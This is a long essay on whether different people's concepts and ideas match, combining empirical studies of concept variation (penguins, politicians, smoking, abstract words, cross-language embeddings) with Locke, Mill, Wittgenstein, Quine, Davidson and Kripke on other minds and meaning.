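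The researchers set the model's expected rate of agreement between two people in a group at 88 percent, which is how often people gave the same answer when asked a question twice. This is a demanding standard, because two people count as having the same concept only if their answers match about as well as one person's first and second answers.

Ninety people are unlikely to include every variant that exists. To estimate how many they had missed, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a place after catching only some of the animals. If many species turn up just once in the catch, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. In its basic form, the estimate is

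S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of groups in the sample, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds 89/90 × 16/4, or about 4, so the estimate is 14. (Marti and colleagues used a refined version that also takes account of groups of three and four.)

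The study found 5 to 13 groups for each animal in its samples and 9 to 19 for each politician. Its estimates for the whole population ranged from about 5 to 50. The paper summarizes these results as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns, so the upper part of that range comes from the population estimates.

The number of groups can be misleading if one is very large. If 90 people out of 100 belonged to one group and the other ten each had a group to themselves, there would be eleven variants, but two people picked at random would still share one about 81 percent of the time. The real groups were more even. The chance that two random people shared a variant was between about 14 and 70 percent for animals, depending on the word, and between 13 and 33 percent for politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste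 Kidd, the senior author, put the chance at around 12 percent for penguins, slightly below the published range for animals.

The participants had little idea how many people agreed with them. Whether almost nobody did or nearly 80 percent did, they guessed that about two thirds would. Their guesses rose reliably only when agreement was higher still. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?* (2022), by Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reports a similar result. When people were asked whether a seal is more similar to a penguin or a whale, 44 percent chose the whale, and those people thought that 75 percent would do the same. Locke held that speakers assume others share their ideas. These guesses are about the closest thing to a measurement of that assumption, and they suggest he was right that speakers make it.

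Marti and colleagues say that agreement between people averaged 50 percent and ranged from 33 to 62, but it is unclear what the 33 percent measures. It cannot be the proportion of pairs who gave the same answer, because when a question has only two answers, random pairs of people must agree at least about half the time. With the split over the seal, the proportion of pairs who agree is 0.44² + 0.56², or about 51 percent, and a less even split would give a higher proportion.

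In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said whether the adjectives applied, answering questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. This time there were 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. The researchers reported a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the counts from the two experiments, and took this as support for the counts. But cosine similarity tends to be high for any two lists of positive numbers. If one word had 5 groups in the first experiment and 10 in the second, and another had 10 and then 5, the similarity would still be 0.8.

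### What the count depends on

People's ideas of a penguin may vary along a continuum rather than fall into ten or so separate groups. People might differ smoothly in how much weight they give to where an animal lives, just as they differ smoothly in height. The model would still put them into groups, and with more questions it could distinguish more groups, as a finer ruler distinguishes more heights. Marti and colleagues expect that a longer list of questions would reveal more variants. The figure of 12 percent therefore depends on the 36 questions asked as well as on the choice of penguins. It would presumably fall towards zero with enough questions, and it would be close to 100 if the only question were whether penguins have feathers.

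The 88 percent reliability also comes from a single session, in which people may have remembered what they had just said. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to a category. People disagreed with each other most about the less typical cases, and they also sometimes changed their own answers about these cases in a later session. If Anna's answer on a doubtful case changes from month to month, a disagreement with Ben on one occasion is little evidence of a lasting difference between their ideas.

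Two people who know the same things about seals can also answer differently because they compare seals with other animals in different respects. A seal is like a whale because both are mammals, and like a penguin because both spend part of their time on land. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) looked for general habits of this kind by asking 80 people questions such as whether a train is more similar to a motorcycle, which is the same kind of thing, or to a platform, which goes with it. People who preferred the same kind of thing for objects also tended to do so for animals, with a correlation of 0.33. So someone's answer about lions partly reflects how she compares things in general, and not only her idea of a lion. But the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

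Some of the remaining differences are consistent from one task to another. In *Local but not global graph theoretic measures of semantic networks*, Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023) had people rate the similarity of pairs of words and also arrange words on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In four experiments with 70 people each, those who treated a pair such as dog and cat as especially alike in one task tended to do so in the other. Overall features of a person's answers, such as a tendency to find everything similar, were less consistent between tasks. So people seem to differ in how they relate particular things, not only in how they use a rating scale.

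### Different concepts or different beliefs?

Suppose Anna thinks penguins are heavy and Ben thinks they are light. Kidd told Scientific American that people presumably disagree about this because they have never lifted one. Someone who has watched penguins waddle may guess that they are heavy, and someone who has learned that birds have light skeletons may guess the opposite. But this sounds like an ordinary disagreement about penguins, which a set of scales could settle. If Anna and Ben are disagreeing about the same birds, it is odd to conclude that they have different concepts. (They might also agree about the weight and differ over what counts as heavy. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that their adjectives may mean different things to different people.)

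Philosophers sometimes distinguish a *concept* from a *conception*. The concept determines what someone is thinking about, and the conception is what that person believes about it. Burge's patient had the same concept of arthritis as his doctor, but a mistaken conception of it. In these terms, Marti and colleagues mostly measured conceptions.

Their own results for politicians support this reading. "Joe Biden" is a proper name, so in Mill's terms it has no connotation for people to differ about. Two voters who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting must mean the same man, since otherwise they would not be disagreeing. Yet the method found more variants for politicians than for animals. It evidently responds to differences of opinion, and it cannot separate these from differences in meaning.

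The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw this line. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he attacked the view that some statements are true because of what their words mean, while others are true because of the facts. He argued that attempts to define "true by meaning" rely on the idea that two expressions can have the same meaning, which needs just as much explaining. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and no statement is safe from revision. For example, when people stopped calling whales fish, they may have learned something about whales, or they may have started using "fish" differently. On Quine's view, we shouldn't assume that there is a fact about which of these happened, or about whether Anna and Ben share a concept of a penguin.

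The British philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people draw the distinction easily and agree about new cases. If a man says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him. If he says the child is an adult and insists he means it literally, we don't understand him. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no difference at all. But Quine could still say the difference is one of degree, since we are far more reluctant to give up some beliefs than others.

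A difference of degree may be enough for comparing Anna with Ben. If they weigh a penguin and then agree, they differed only in what they believed. If they both know that the animal in the lane had a donkey for a father, and Ben still calls it a horse, they differ about what the word applies to. Researchers could also ask about imaginary cases, such as whether penguins would still be penguins if they turned out to be as light as sparrows, or whether a bird that looked like a penguin but hatched from an albatross's egg would be one. They could check whether people accept correction, as Burge's patient did. These methods would separate the disagreements that go away when people have the facts from those that don't. Quine would not have thought that they isolate meanings, because what people say about imaginary cases also depends on what they believe. Marti and colleagues did not ask such questions.

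As Duan and Lupyan recount, Anna Suessbrick and two colleagues (2000) examined how people understood an American government survey that asks whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half of the respondents counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half counted all puffs. Some 23 percent counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54 percent included any they took even one puff from. They also differed about whether hand-rolled, clove or marijuana cigarettes count. Across the 37 concepts the researchers tested this way, only 51 percent of respondents endorsed the majority interpretation.

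Different beliefs about smoking can't easily explain this. A man who took one puff and threw the cigarette away knows what he did, but he has to decide whether to call it smoking a cigarette. Two people with identical histories could therefore give the government different answers. *Individual differences in word senses* (2022) reports similar disagreement among participants who sorted sentences by the sense in which a word was used. Their average agreement over 24 tasks fell below an established threshold for acceptable agreement.

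People who share a concept may also disagree about whether a word applies because the case is borderline. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), tried to separate borderline cases from conceptual differences by using cartoon faces. A first group of 253 people tried to make the faces look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, adjusting one feature at a time and passing each face on to the next person. A second group of 684 people then rated the resulting faces for six emotions. As one would expect, their judgments of whether a face was positive or negative overall differed most for the ambiguous faces. But their ratings of how happy a face was differed more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones.

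Liu and colleagues conclude that people's concepts of happiness vary even where there is no ambiguity. They compare this to Quine's image of bushes clipped to the same outward shape while the branches inside grow differently. But their result might only mean that people differ about how happy a broad smile is. The raters agreed more about labels that plainly did not fit, such as "sad" for a happy face. If two people call the same faces happy and refuse to call them sad, but one moves the rating slider further, it isn't obvious that their concepts differ.

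### Abstract words

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, found that people differed more over words as the words became more abstract, both in how they rated the words' relatedness and in their brain activity in response to each word. One might expect this, because nobody can point to justice as they can to a horse. The study tested 20 adults on 90 Chinese nouns, which ranged from physical objects to "relationship" and "effect", according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*. Agreement was not high even for concrete words. Lupyan and colleagues cite the study for the finding that when two people sort such words by similarity, the correlation between them rarely exceeds 0.5.

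By contrast, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* that brain activity was more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. They scanned three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people while the participants rated how familiar they were with nouns, 806 in total, and the result held in all three groups. The study is only a conference abstract so far, but it covers many more words than Wang and Bi's.

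Botch and Finn point out in *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals* that a difference between two people's brain activity is hard to interpret without also checking how consistent each person's activity is. If Anna's brain response to "justice" changes every time she hears the word, it will match Ben's poorly even if they understand the word in the same way. For now, the ratings suggest that people's ideas differ more for abstract words, but the brain data do not settle the question.

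### Words in different languages

If words such as "dog" and "water" label concepts that everyone has, their translations should mean nearly the same thing in every language. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur, so that words with similar contexts get similar numbers. For each word, they found its closest neighbours in one language, then checked whether the translations of those neighbours were about as close to the word's own translation.

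In English, for example, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, the similarities of the corresponding words to "beau" are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. A word's score is the correlation between two such lists, averaged over both directions of translation. These three neighbours alone would give a correlation of about 0.16, but the actual calculation uses more.

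Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives had the highest scores, between 0.49 and 0.84. Thompson and colleagues think this is because these words form tight systems. For example, five and ten have to be related in the same way in any language that counts in tens. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Concrete words did no better than abstract ones overall. But Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found less variation for concrete meanings in a study of 35 languages, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*.

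These scores are less dramatic than they look, because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53, and "rustle" scored 0, though English speakers presumably agree on what it means. But noise can't explain everything, since words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for geography and the history of the languages.

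These may not be differences in meaning. People who herd sheep with dogs will write about dogs differently from people who keep them as pets, so the word will have different neighbours, but both groups may apply it to the same animals. The same problem affects comparisons within one language. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* (Johns, 2024) used the writing of 500 Reddit users, at least 3.8 million words from each, and found significant differences in how individuals used words. But people who talk about different things will use a word in different contexts even when they mean the same thing by it.

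### What this means for the two views

Most of these findings are compatible with the shared-concept view. Frege expected people's ideas of Bucephalus to differ, and he would have expected the same for penguins. The answers about smoking are a bigger problem. A defender of the view could say that many of the respondents misunderstand "smoking a cigarette", but there are no experts on what counts as smoking who could say which ones. The alternative is that the respondents have different concepts and had never noticed. This would matter little if it happened with only one phrase, but the figures for the 37 concepts suggest that it is common. If so, the view may be true of "penguin" and "seven" but false of many other everyday expressions.

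The overlap view correctly predicts that people's ideas will differ, but it also has to explain why people who differ so much about penguins never confuse them with albatrosses. "There's something that's shared," the psychologist Susan Gelman told Scientific American. It could be a nucleus like Mill's, but the experiments of Marti and colleagues were not well suited to finding one, because their list of features included only single-word adjectives. Participants said whether a penguin is majestic, but not whether it is a bird or lays eggs, which are the ideas everyone is most likely to share. The adjectives people did agree on would not identify the animal, because a salmon is also slippery and has no feathers. The chance that two people share a variant doesn't settle the matter either, because, as with the five speakers and their gold, an average over pairs doesn't show whether there is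 a feature common to all.

The differences have some effect on communication. In another experiment by Duan and Lupyan, 48 people gave three one-word clues for each of 20 words, such as "Nile", "reptile" and "river" for a crocodile, and 154 others tried to guess the words. Pairs with similar habits of comparison did slightly better, though the effect was barely significant. Unlike people in a conversation, the guessers could not ask questions. Kidd recommends asking "What do you mean?" This would work well for smoking, because Ben can say whether he counts a single puff. It would work less well if Anna wanted to know what he means by calling a seal graceful, because he would have to explain it in other words, which she might also understand differently.

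## How could one mind confirm that another's ideas match its own?

Anna has to use her own ideas to understand whatever Ben says to explain "graceful", so she might want a way of checking his ideas that doesn't depend on words. She can watch what he does, compare his body with hers and show him new cases. But she can't inspect his ideas, and it isn't obvious that anything she can observe will make up for that.

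### Two doubts about Ben

Anna might doubt whether Ben has a mind at all, or she might assume he has one and doubt whether its contents resemble hers. Philosophers have often discussed these doubts together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) described the problem as how to justify the belief that other people have minds "very like our own", which covers both. The entry's newer text separates them. Its "thick" problem is whether everyone else might be an automaton without thoughts or feelings, and its "thin" problem is whether one is wrong about what somebody thinks or feels. It adds that philosophers used to pay almost no attention to whether solving the thick problem would help with the thin one.

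A proof that Ben has thoughts probably wouldn't help Anna much, because it would not tell her whether his idea of a horse includes a saddle. She may also make progress on the thin problem while the thick one stays unsolved. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that we can know what others think and feel, but merely presuppose that they have minds. On his account, a wife can't see her husband's anger, but she can see that he is angry if he would not look that way to her unless he was. This condition suits anger, which tends to show in a face, better than it suits the way a bay coat looks to Ben.

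On the shared-concept view, Anna can test Ben's grasp of the concept without comparing his idea with her own, as a geometry teacher does when she checks whether a pupil can pick out triangles and follow a proof about them. The pupil either has grasped the concept or hasn't, though the teacher may be more or less sure which. On the overlap view, the match between Anna's and Ben's ideas would usually be a matter of degree, and Anna would have to estimate it without being able to compare the two ideas directly.

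Telepathy would not solve this problem. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that if one person came to have another's experience, it would then be the first person's experience. In this respect, he wrote, "telepathy is no better than the telephone". Suppose a machine gave Anna an experience exactly like the one Ben has when he thinks of a horse. To know that the copy was accurate, she would have to compare it with Ben's experience, but the machine was meant to give her access to that experience in the first place. Ayer thought knowledge of the past was different, because Anna could not have been Ben but could have seen Bucephalus if she had lived at the right time.

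### Locke's violet and marigold

Locke described a mismatch that no conversation would reveal. Suppose a violet produces in one man the idea that a marigold produces in another, and vice versa.

| | Idea from a violet | Word for it | Idea from a marigold | Word for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | P | "blue" | Q | "yellow" |
| **Ben** | Q | "blue" | P | "yellow" |

Ben learned "blue" from violets and other blue things, so he attached the word to whatever idea they gave him. He will always call violets blue, as Anna does. The two differ only in the idea that violets give them, and Anna can observe only the flower and the word. The same holds for any swap of ideas, because Ben attaches his words to the swapped ideas and so still gives things the same names as Anna.

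Locke concluded that nobody could know of such a difference, "because one man's mind could not pass into another man's body". He also thought it would do no harm, since Ben could tell the flowers apart and talk about them as well as anyone, and neither his ideas nor Anna's would be false. Locke was still inclined to believe that different people's ideas of a colour are nearly always too alike to tell apart. He said there were many reasons for this opinion but didn't give any, because he thought even a proof of the opposite would be of little use.

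Locke had sounded more confident a few paragraphs earlier, where he wrote that people can easily check simple ideas such as red or bitter against the objects that have these qualities, so the ideas they call by these names are usually the same as other people's. But this check shows only that Ben applies "red" to the right objects, which he would do even if his ideas were swapped. The check would be more useful against a mistake such as joining a horse's shape to the power of barking, Locke's own example of a false idea of a horse, because Ben would expect horses to bark and find that they don't.

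Locke thought that people's ideas were much more likely to differ for a word like "justice" than for one like "blue", because there is no object to check "justice" against, only the ideas of people who seem to use the word properly. But ideas of justice are easier to compare in one respect, because Ben can say what he includes in his, which he can't do for blue. Anna can then ask whether justice requires treating people equally, or keeping promises to the dead.

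Real colours may be harder to swap than P and Q, because a swap might disturb the similarities among them, which psychologists have tried to measure. But Locke needs only one possible difference that leaves everything people do unchanged to make his point.

### Mill's argument from his own case

John Stuart Mill thought that we could use experience to reason from our own minds to other people's. In his book on Hamilton, he described a sequence he finds in himself, in which something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people he observes only the first and last steps, but they follow each other as regularly as they do in him, so he infers a feeling in between. Mill compared this to Newton, who had to show only that the force that makes an apple fall was enough to hold the planets in their orbits, not that no other force could.

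The best-known objection is that Mill generalizes from a single instance. Benham quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who thought an argument from one case to billions of people was "hardly deserving of the title 'argument.'" Ayer defended Mill on the ground that Anna has observed many connections between her feelings and her behaviour, in all sorts of circumstances. Alec Hyslop instead relied on the assumption that like causes have like effects. If a state of Anna's body causes her to feel pain, a similar state of Ben's body should cause a similar feeling in him. Hyslop argued that we can't assume the reverse, that like effects have like causes, because Ben's wincing might have a purely physical cause.

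These defences support the claim that Ben has a mind better than they support the claim that his ideas match Anna's. Someone who opens one watch and finds a spring may reasonably expect some mechanism in the next watch, but she has no idea whether it will have the same inscription inside the lid. She would need to know how much watches vary, and she can't learn that from one watch. The usual estimate of variation in a sample divides the sum of the squared differences from the average by n − 1, where n is the number of cases. With one case, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Anna can use her thousands of experiences to estimate how much her own ideas vary from day to day, but not how much ideas vary from person to person.

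Mill's statement of the argument doesn't address this problem. He wrote that the middle link must be either the same in others as in himself or different, and then that he must believe other people are either alive or automatons. But Ben might be alive and still have different feelings from Mill's. Mill can hardly have meant to rule this out, since he says in the preceding chapter that colours, tastes and smells vary from person to person. As far as he knew, only qualities such as shape and resistance to touch were the same for everybody.

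Hyslop's principle offers some help with matching, because bodies can be more or less alike. If Anna and Ben have very similar eyes and nerves, she has a reason to expect that violets look similar to them, and she has less reason if he is colour-blind. But she has to assume that small bodily differences produce only small differences in experience, and the evidence for that also comes from her own case.

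Other philosophers argue that minds are the best explanation of how people behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Pargetter rejected three alternatives as implausible: that God moves other people like puppets, that only Pargetter's own behaviour has mental causes, and that other people have mental states of an entirely different nature. The last may well be implausible, but other people's mental states could still differ from his in many ways without being entirely different. Defenders of this argument count it an advantage that it can establish the existence of minds unlike ours, including those of animals. Because it allows for such differences, it gives Anna little reason to think that Ben's ideas are like hers in detail.

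Wittgenstein raised a more basic difficulty. He wrote that it is "none too easy" to imagine someone else's pain on the model of one's own, because one has to use a pain one feels as the model for a pain one does not feel. This differs from imagining that the pain in one's hand has moved to one's arm. If Anna learned what pain is only by attending to her own, it is unclear how she got an idea of pain that could apply to Ben. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, a true solipsist understands "pain" to mean "my pain", and so can make no sense of anyone else being in pain.

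### The beetle and the diary

In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says he knows what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might contain quite different things, or things that keep changing. Wittgenstein argues that if these people still have a use for the word, it does not name the thing in the box. A box could even be empty without changing how they use the word.

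Locke considered the same case but concluded that "blue" stands for P when Anna says it and for Q when Ben does. Wittgenstein answers that if P and Q make no difference to how anyone uses the word, they are not part of its meaning. Anna can therefore know what Ben means by "blue" without knowing which of them he has.

The private language argument goes further and casts doubt on whether Anna can give a word a purely private meaning even for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* defines such a language as one that only its originator could possibly understand, because its words refer to things nobody else can access. An ordinary secret code doesn't count, since somebody could break it. Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a certain sensation. He writes "S" each day he has it, and he defines the sign only by concentrating on the sensation as he writes.

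When the diarist writes "S" on a later day, he could mean the sort of sensation he is having now. But then "this is S" is true whatever he is feeling, so he reports nothing by writing it. He could instead mean the sensation he called "S" the first time. This requires that he gave the sign a definite meaning on that occasion, with a right and a wrong way to use it afterwards. Wittgenstein claims that nothing in the story gave it such a meaning. Whatever seems right to the diarist is right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'".

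The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as an argument about the diarist's original act of definition, because even a perfect memory can't recall a meaning that he never established. Wittgenstein compares relying on memory here to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Many readers have instead taken the argument to be about bad memory. On their reading, the diarist can't check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's, so he never knows whether he is using the sign correctly. Critics replied that memory is just as fallible about public things, so the argument would make every language impossible. The encyclopedia holds that both sides misread the passage.

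He then supposes that whenever the diarist has the sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. "S" now has a use, because the diarist can tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising. But anyone can understand this use, and it no longer matters whether the sensation is "really" the same each time. If the diarist is wrong about that but his blood pressure has still risen, the mistake makes no difference.

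Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, maintains that Wittgenstein's passage about the diary cannot be cogent, and that languages which just happen to be private add to its problems. A less technical reply is that something can be irrelevant to the meaning of a word and still exist and matter. If one beetle box contains a diamond and another contains a dead wasp, the owners are not equally well off, even though they use "beetle" in the same way. Likewise, if violets look to Ben as marigolds look to Anna, their lives differ, though not in what they mean by "blue". Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that Anna can understand Ben without settling whether their experiences differ in this way, which she may still want to know.

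A difference that nobody has detected yet may still be detectable. The English chemist John Dalton had used colour words for years before he noticed, in the 1790s, that a geranium which looked blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. Most of his friends saw no such change, though his brother did. Dalton's colour-blindness had always affected which colours he could tell apart, but he didn't realize it until he saw the geranium change.

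Most of Ben's idea of a horse can show in his behaviour, unlike a beetle in a box. If his idea includes a saddle, this will show in what he draws, what surprises him and which animals he hesitates to call horses. The beetle argument applies only to whatever doesn't show in his behaviour, such as the way brown looks to him.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine thought that much is left undetermined even in the part of meaning that shows in behaviour. In the preface to *Word and Object* (1960), he wrote that we can justify comparing meanings only through people's dispositions to respond to things that others can observe too. He imagined a linguist who arrives among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist later tries the word himself. People agree when there is a rabbit about and disagree when there isn't, so he writes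 down "rabbit" as its translation.

But "gavagai" might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is there, so are a rabbit stage and some rabbit parts, so people would agree to the word on exactly the same occasions whichever it meant. In the passage reprinted in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine says the linguist assumes that these people, like him, have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

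The linguist can't settle the translation by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that, because he must first learn how to say "the same". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that the sentence he translates as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" might also mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and the answer would be yes in both cases. The linguist can keep the strange translation of "gavagai" as long as he changes his other translations to compensate, much as Ben's vocabulary made up for his swapped ideas of colour.

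Longer phrases might limit these changes. A brown rabbit with a white tail has a white part, so if "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, people should be willing to call the tail a white gavagai. If they refuse, "gavagai" seems more likely to mean "rabbit". Quine could reply that their word for "white" might mean "belonging to a white animal" when used with "gavagai". This is possible, but it makes the translation more complicated. Williams (2008) notes in *Gavagai again* that Gareth Evans and Fodor both offered counterexamples to Quine's claim, and that other philosophers have proposed repairs.

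Locke thought there was a fact about how violets look to Ben, though Anna could never know it, whereas Quine thought that when two translations fit everything people are disposed to say and do, there is no further fact about which one is right. He applied this to speakers of the same language too, since Anna could in principle reinterpret Ben's English in the same way. If Quine is right, nothing hidden in Ben's mind settles whether he means horses or stages of horses.

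This is hard to believe about oneself. Anna seems to know without a linguist's help that she was thinking about a horse and not a part of one. Quine could say that she is only repeating her own words, which are open to the same reinterpretations. But even a reader who finds this unconvincing should accept his narrower point that when the linguist chooses "rabbit", he assumes that people elsewhere divide up the world much as he does, and their agreement about when to say the word doesn't prove it.

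### Davidson on making sense of other people

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume something like this. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes. When Ben called the mule in the lane a horse, he might have mistaken it for one, or he might have been using "horse" to include mules. Anna can't work out either what he means or what he believes without assuming something about the other.

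Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, was to begin by assuming that other people are mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. In a 1974 essay, he imagined that a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a "yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" a little differently from you than that he has misjudged the mast's position.

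Using charity as evidence that Ben's ideas match Anna's looks circular, because applying it means assuming that they match. But Davidson offered charity as a condition for attributing beliefs at all, rather than as a discovery. He thought we have no reason to credit a creature with beliefs if we can't find a largely true and coherent pattern in what it does. People can be wrong about a great deal, but they need a background of true beliefs to be mistaken about any particular thing. If Ben took horses to be a kind of weather, for example, it would be hard to credit him with any beliefs about horses.

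Davidson later used the idea of *triangulation* to explain where the common subject matter comes from. Suppose a child says "horse" when a horse comes into view. The causes of her remark include the horse, the light reaching her eyes and the activity in her nerves. We say that she is talking about the horse because we respond to it too, and because we find the things that prompt this response in her similar to one another. A line drawn from the child to the causes of her response would cross a line drawn from us to the causes of ours at the horse. Davidson thought that without a second creature, there would be no way to say which of the causes a thought was about.

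Charity and triangulation support the belief that Anna and Ben live among the same horses and agree about most of them, but not that their ideas match in detail. Because charity favours agreement, it can even conceal the kind of differences Anna is looking for. When she decides that Ben isn't wrong about the mule but uses the word more broadly, she replaces a difference in belief with one in meaning, and his mind remains as different from hers as before.

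Triangulation determines what they are both responding to, but not what else goes into either response. They would both be responding to the violet even if it produced P in her and Q in him. Davidson also accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well, but this didn't worry him. He compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature.

### A hundred agreements

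Behaviour doesn't fully settle whether two people's ideas match, even if we disregard rabbit stages and private colours. Suppose an illustrator draws imaginary animals with seven features that each come in two versions, such as hooves or paws, a mane or no mane, and stripes or a plain coat. This gives 2^7, or 128, different drawings. Anna and Ben sort a hundred of them into "horse" and "not a horse", and agree every time.

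A rule that fits the first hundred drawings could still give either answer for each of the remaining 28, so there are 2^28 (268,435,456) rules that fit. Half of them classify the next drawing as a horse.

Suppose Ben counts anything with hooves and a mane as a horse, while Anna also requires a plain coat. They will differ over the 16 drawings with hooves, a mane and stripes. If all 16 are among the last 28, Anna and Ben will have agreed a hundred times without any sign of the difference. If the next drawing is one of the 16, Ben will call it a horse and Anna will call it a zebra.

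The American philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Suppose Anna and Ben have so far added only numbers below 57. Anna has meant plus and Ben has meant quus, but their answers have always been the same. When someone asks them for 68 + 57, Anna says 125 and Ben says 5. Ben insists that he is doing exactly what he did before, and nothing in their previous answers contradicts him.

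Kripke's sceptic then asks Anna how she knows that she herself meant plus, since her past answers fit quus equally well. If she says that she was following a rule for counting objects, he asks why "count" didn't mean some operation that works like counting only for small heaps. If she says that she was always disposed to answer 125, Kripke replies that this shows only what she would have said, not what she ought to have said. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. This goes further than the problem of comparing two minds, because if nothing about Anna makes it true that she meant plus, there is nothing for Ben's idea to match.

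On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepted that there was no such fact and looked to the community instead. We can say that Ben means plus if the people around him count him as having passed their tests for addition. Those tests are finite too, but on this account passing them is all we can ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this isn't Wittgenstein's view, since he states the paradox about rules and immediately says that it rests on a misunderstanding. It traces the confusion to two senses of "determine". The formula y = 2x mathematically determines a value of y for each x, whatever anyone writes down, while a child's training causally determines what she writes down. The sceptic's demand seems hard to meet because he wants one fact in Anna's past to determine her answers in both senses.

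This is a reasonable defence of the idea that "plus" has a definite meaning, but it doesn't help Anna find out whether Ben means plus. If he meant quus, his training would have had an unusual effect on him, and she would have learned this only from a sum with a large enough number in it.

### What agreement can confirm

Anna is in a better position than one might think from the number of rules that fit the hundred drawings. If the illustrator had shuffled the drawings, the chance that all 16 striped ones would end up among the last 28 would have been less than one in a trillion. Ben's idea could go unnoticed only because the order was badly skewed. A smaller difference would be easier to miss, even if the drawings were shuffled. If he and Anna disagreed about just one drawing, there would be a 28 in 128 chance, or about 22 percent, that it was among those they hadn't reached.

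The strength of the evidence from their agreement therefore depends on how they came across the cases. If they have met animals only on a country road, agreeing a hundred times is very weak evidence that they would agree about zebras. Nobody can pick from all the possible sums with equal chances, because there are infinitely many, so the best Anna can do with plus is to try numbers of very different sizes. She will learn more from asking Ben about cases where two likely ideas would give different answers than from showing him another hundred ordinary horses.

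Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that Ben would always agree with her about the animals on their road or that he would disagree about 3 in every 100. He then agrees with her about the next hundred animals, which are typical. The probability of this result is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.97 to the hundredth power, or about 0.048, under the second, so the odds are now about 21 to 1 that he always agrees. On the overlap view, she has learned that his idea is probably very close to hers in whatever guides his sorting. On the shared-concept view, he either has grasped the concept or hasn't, and she has better evidence that he has, though she still can't be certain.

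She can then test other parts of the idea. She can ask Ben what a horse eats, watch whether he keeps clear of its back legs, or tell him that an animal's father was a donkey. He may do well on some of these tests and badly on others, because each covers a different part of the idea. Each result is evidence about whether their ideas match only to the extent that it is more likely if they match than if they differ, or the reverse.

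In Locke's flower example, Ben would call the violet blue whether it produced P or Q in him. The probability of that answer is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, and Anna's odds stay the same however many violets she asks him about. Any reason she has to think that violets look the same to both of them must come from somewhere else, such as the similarity of their eyes and brains. She can compare as many eyes and brains as she likes, but she will have only the experience that goes with her own.

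## Do matching patterns of similarity show that two people see the same colours?

Anna can't compare the way violets look to Ben with the way they look to her, but she can ask him whether violet looks more like pink or more like yellow. If they both answered questions like this about every pair of colours in a large set, she still wouldn't have access to his experiences, but she would have a table of how they relate to one another and could check whether hers relate in the same way.

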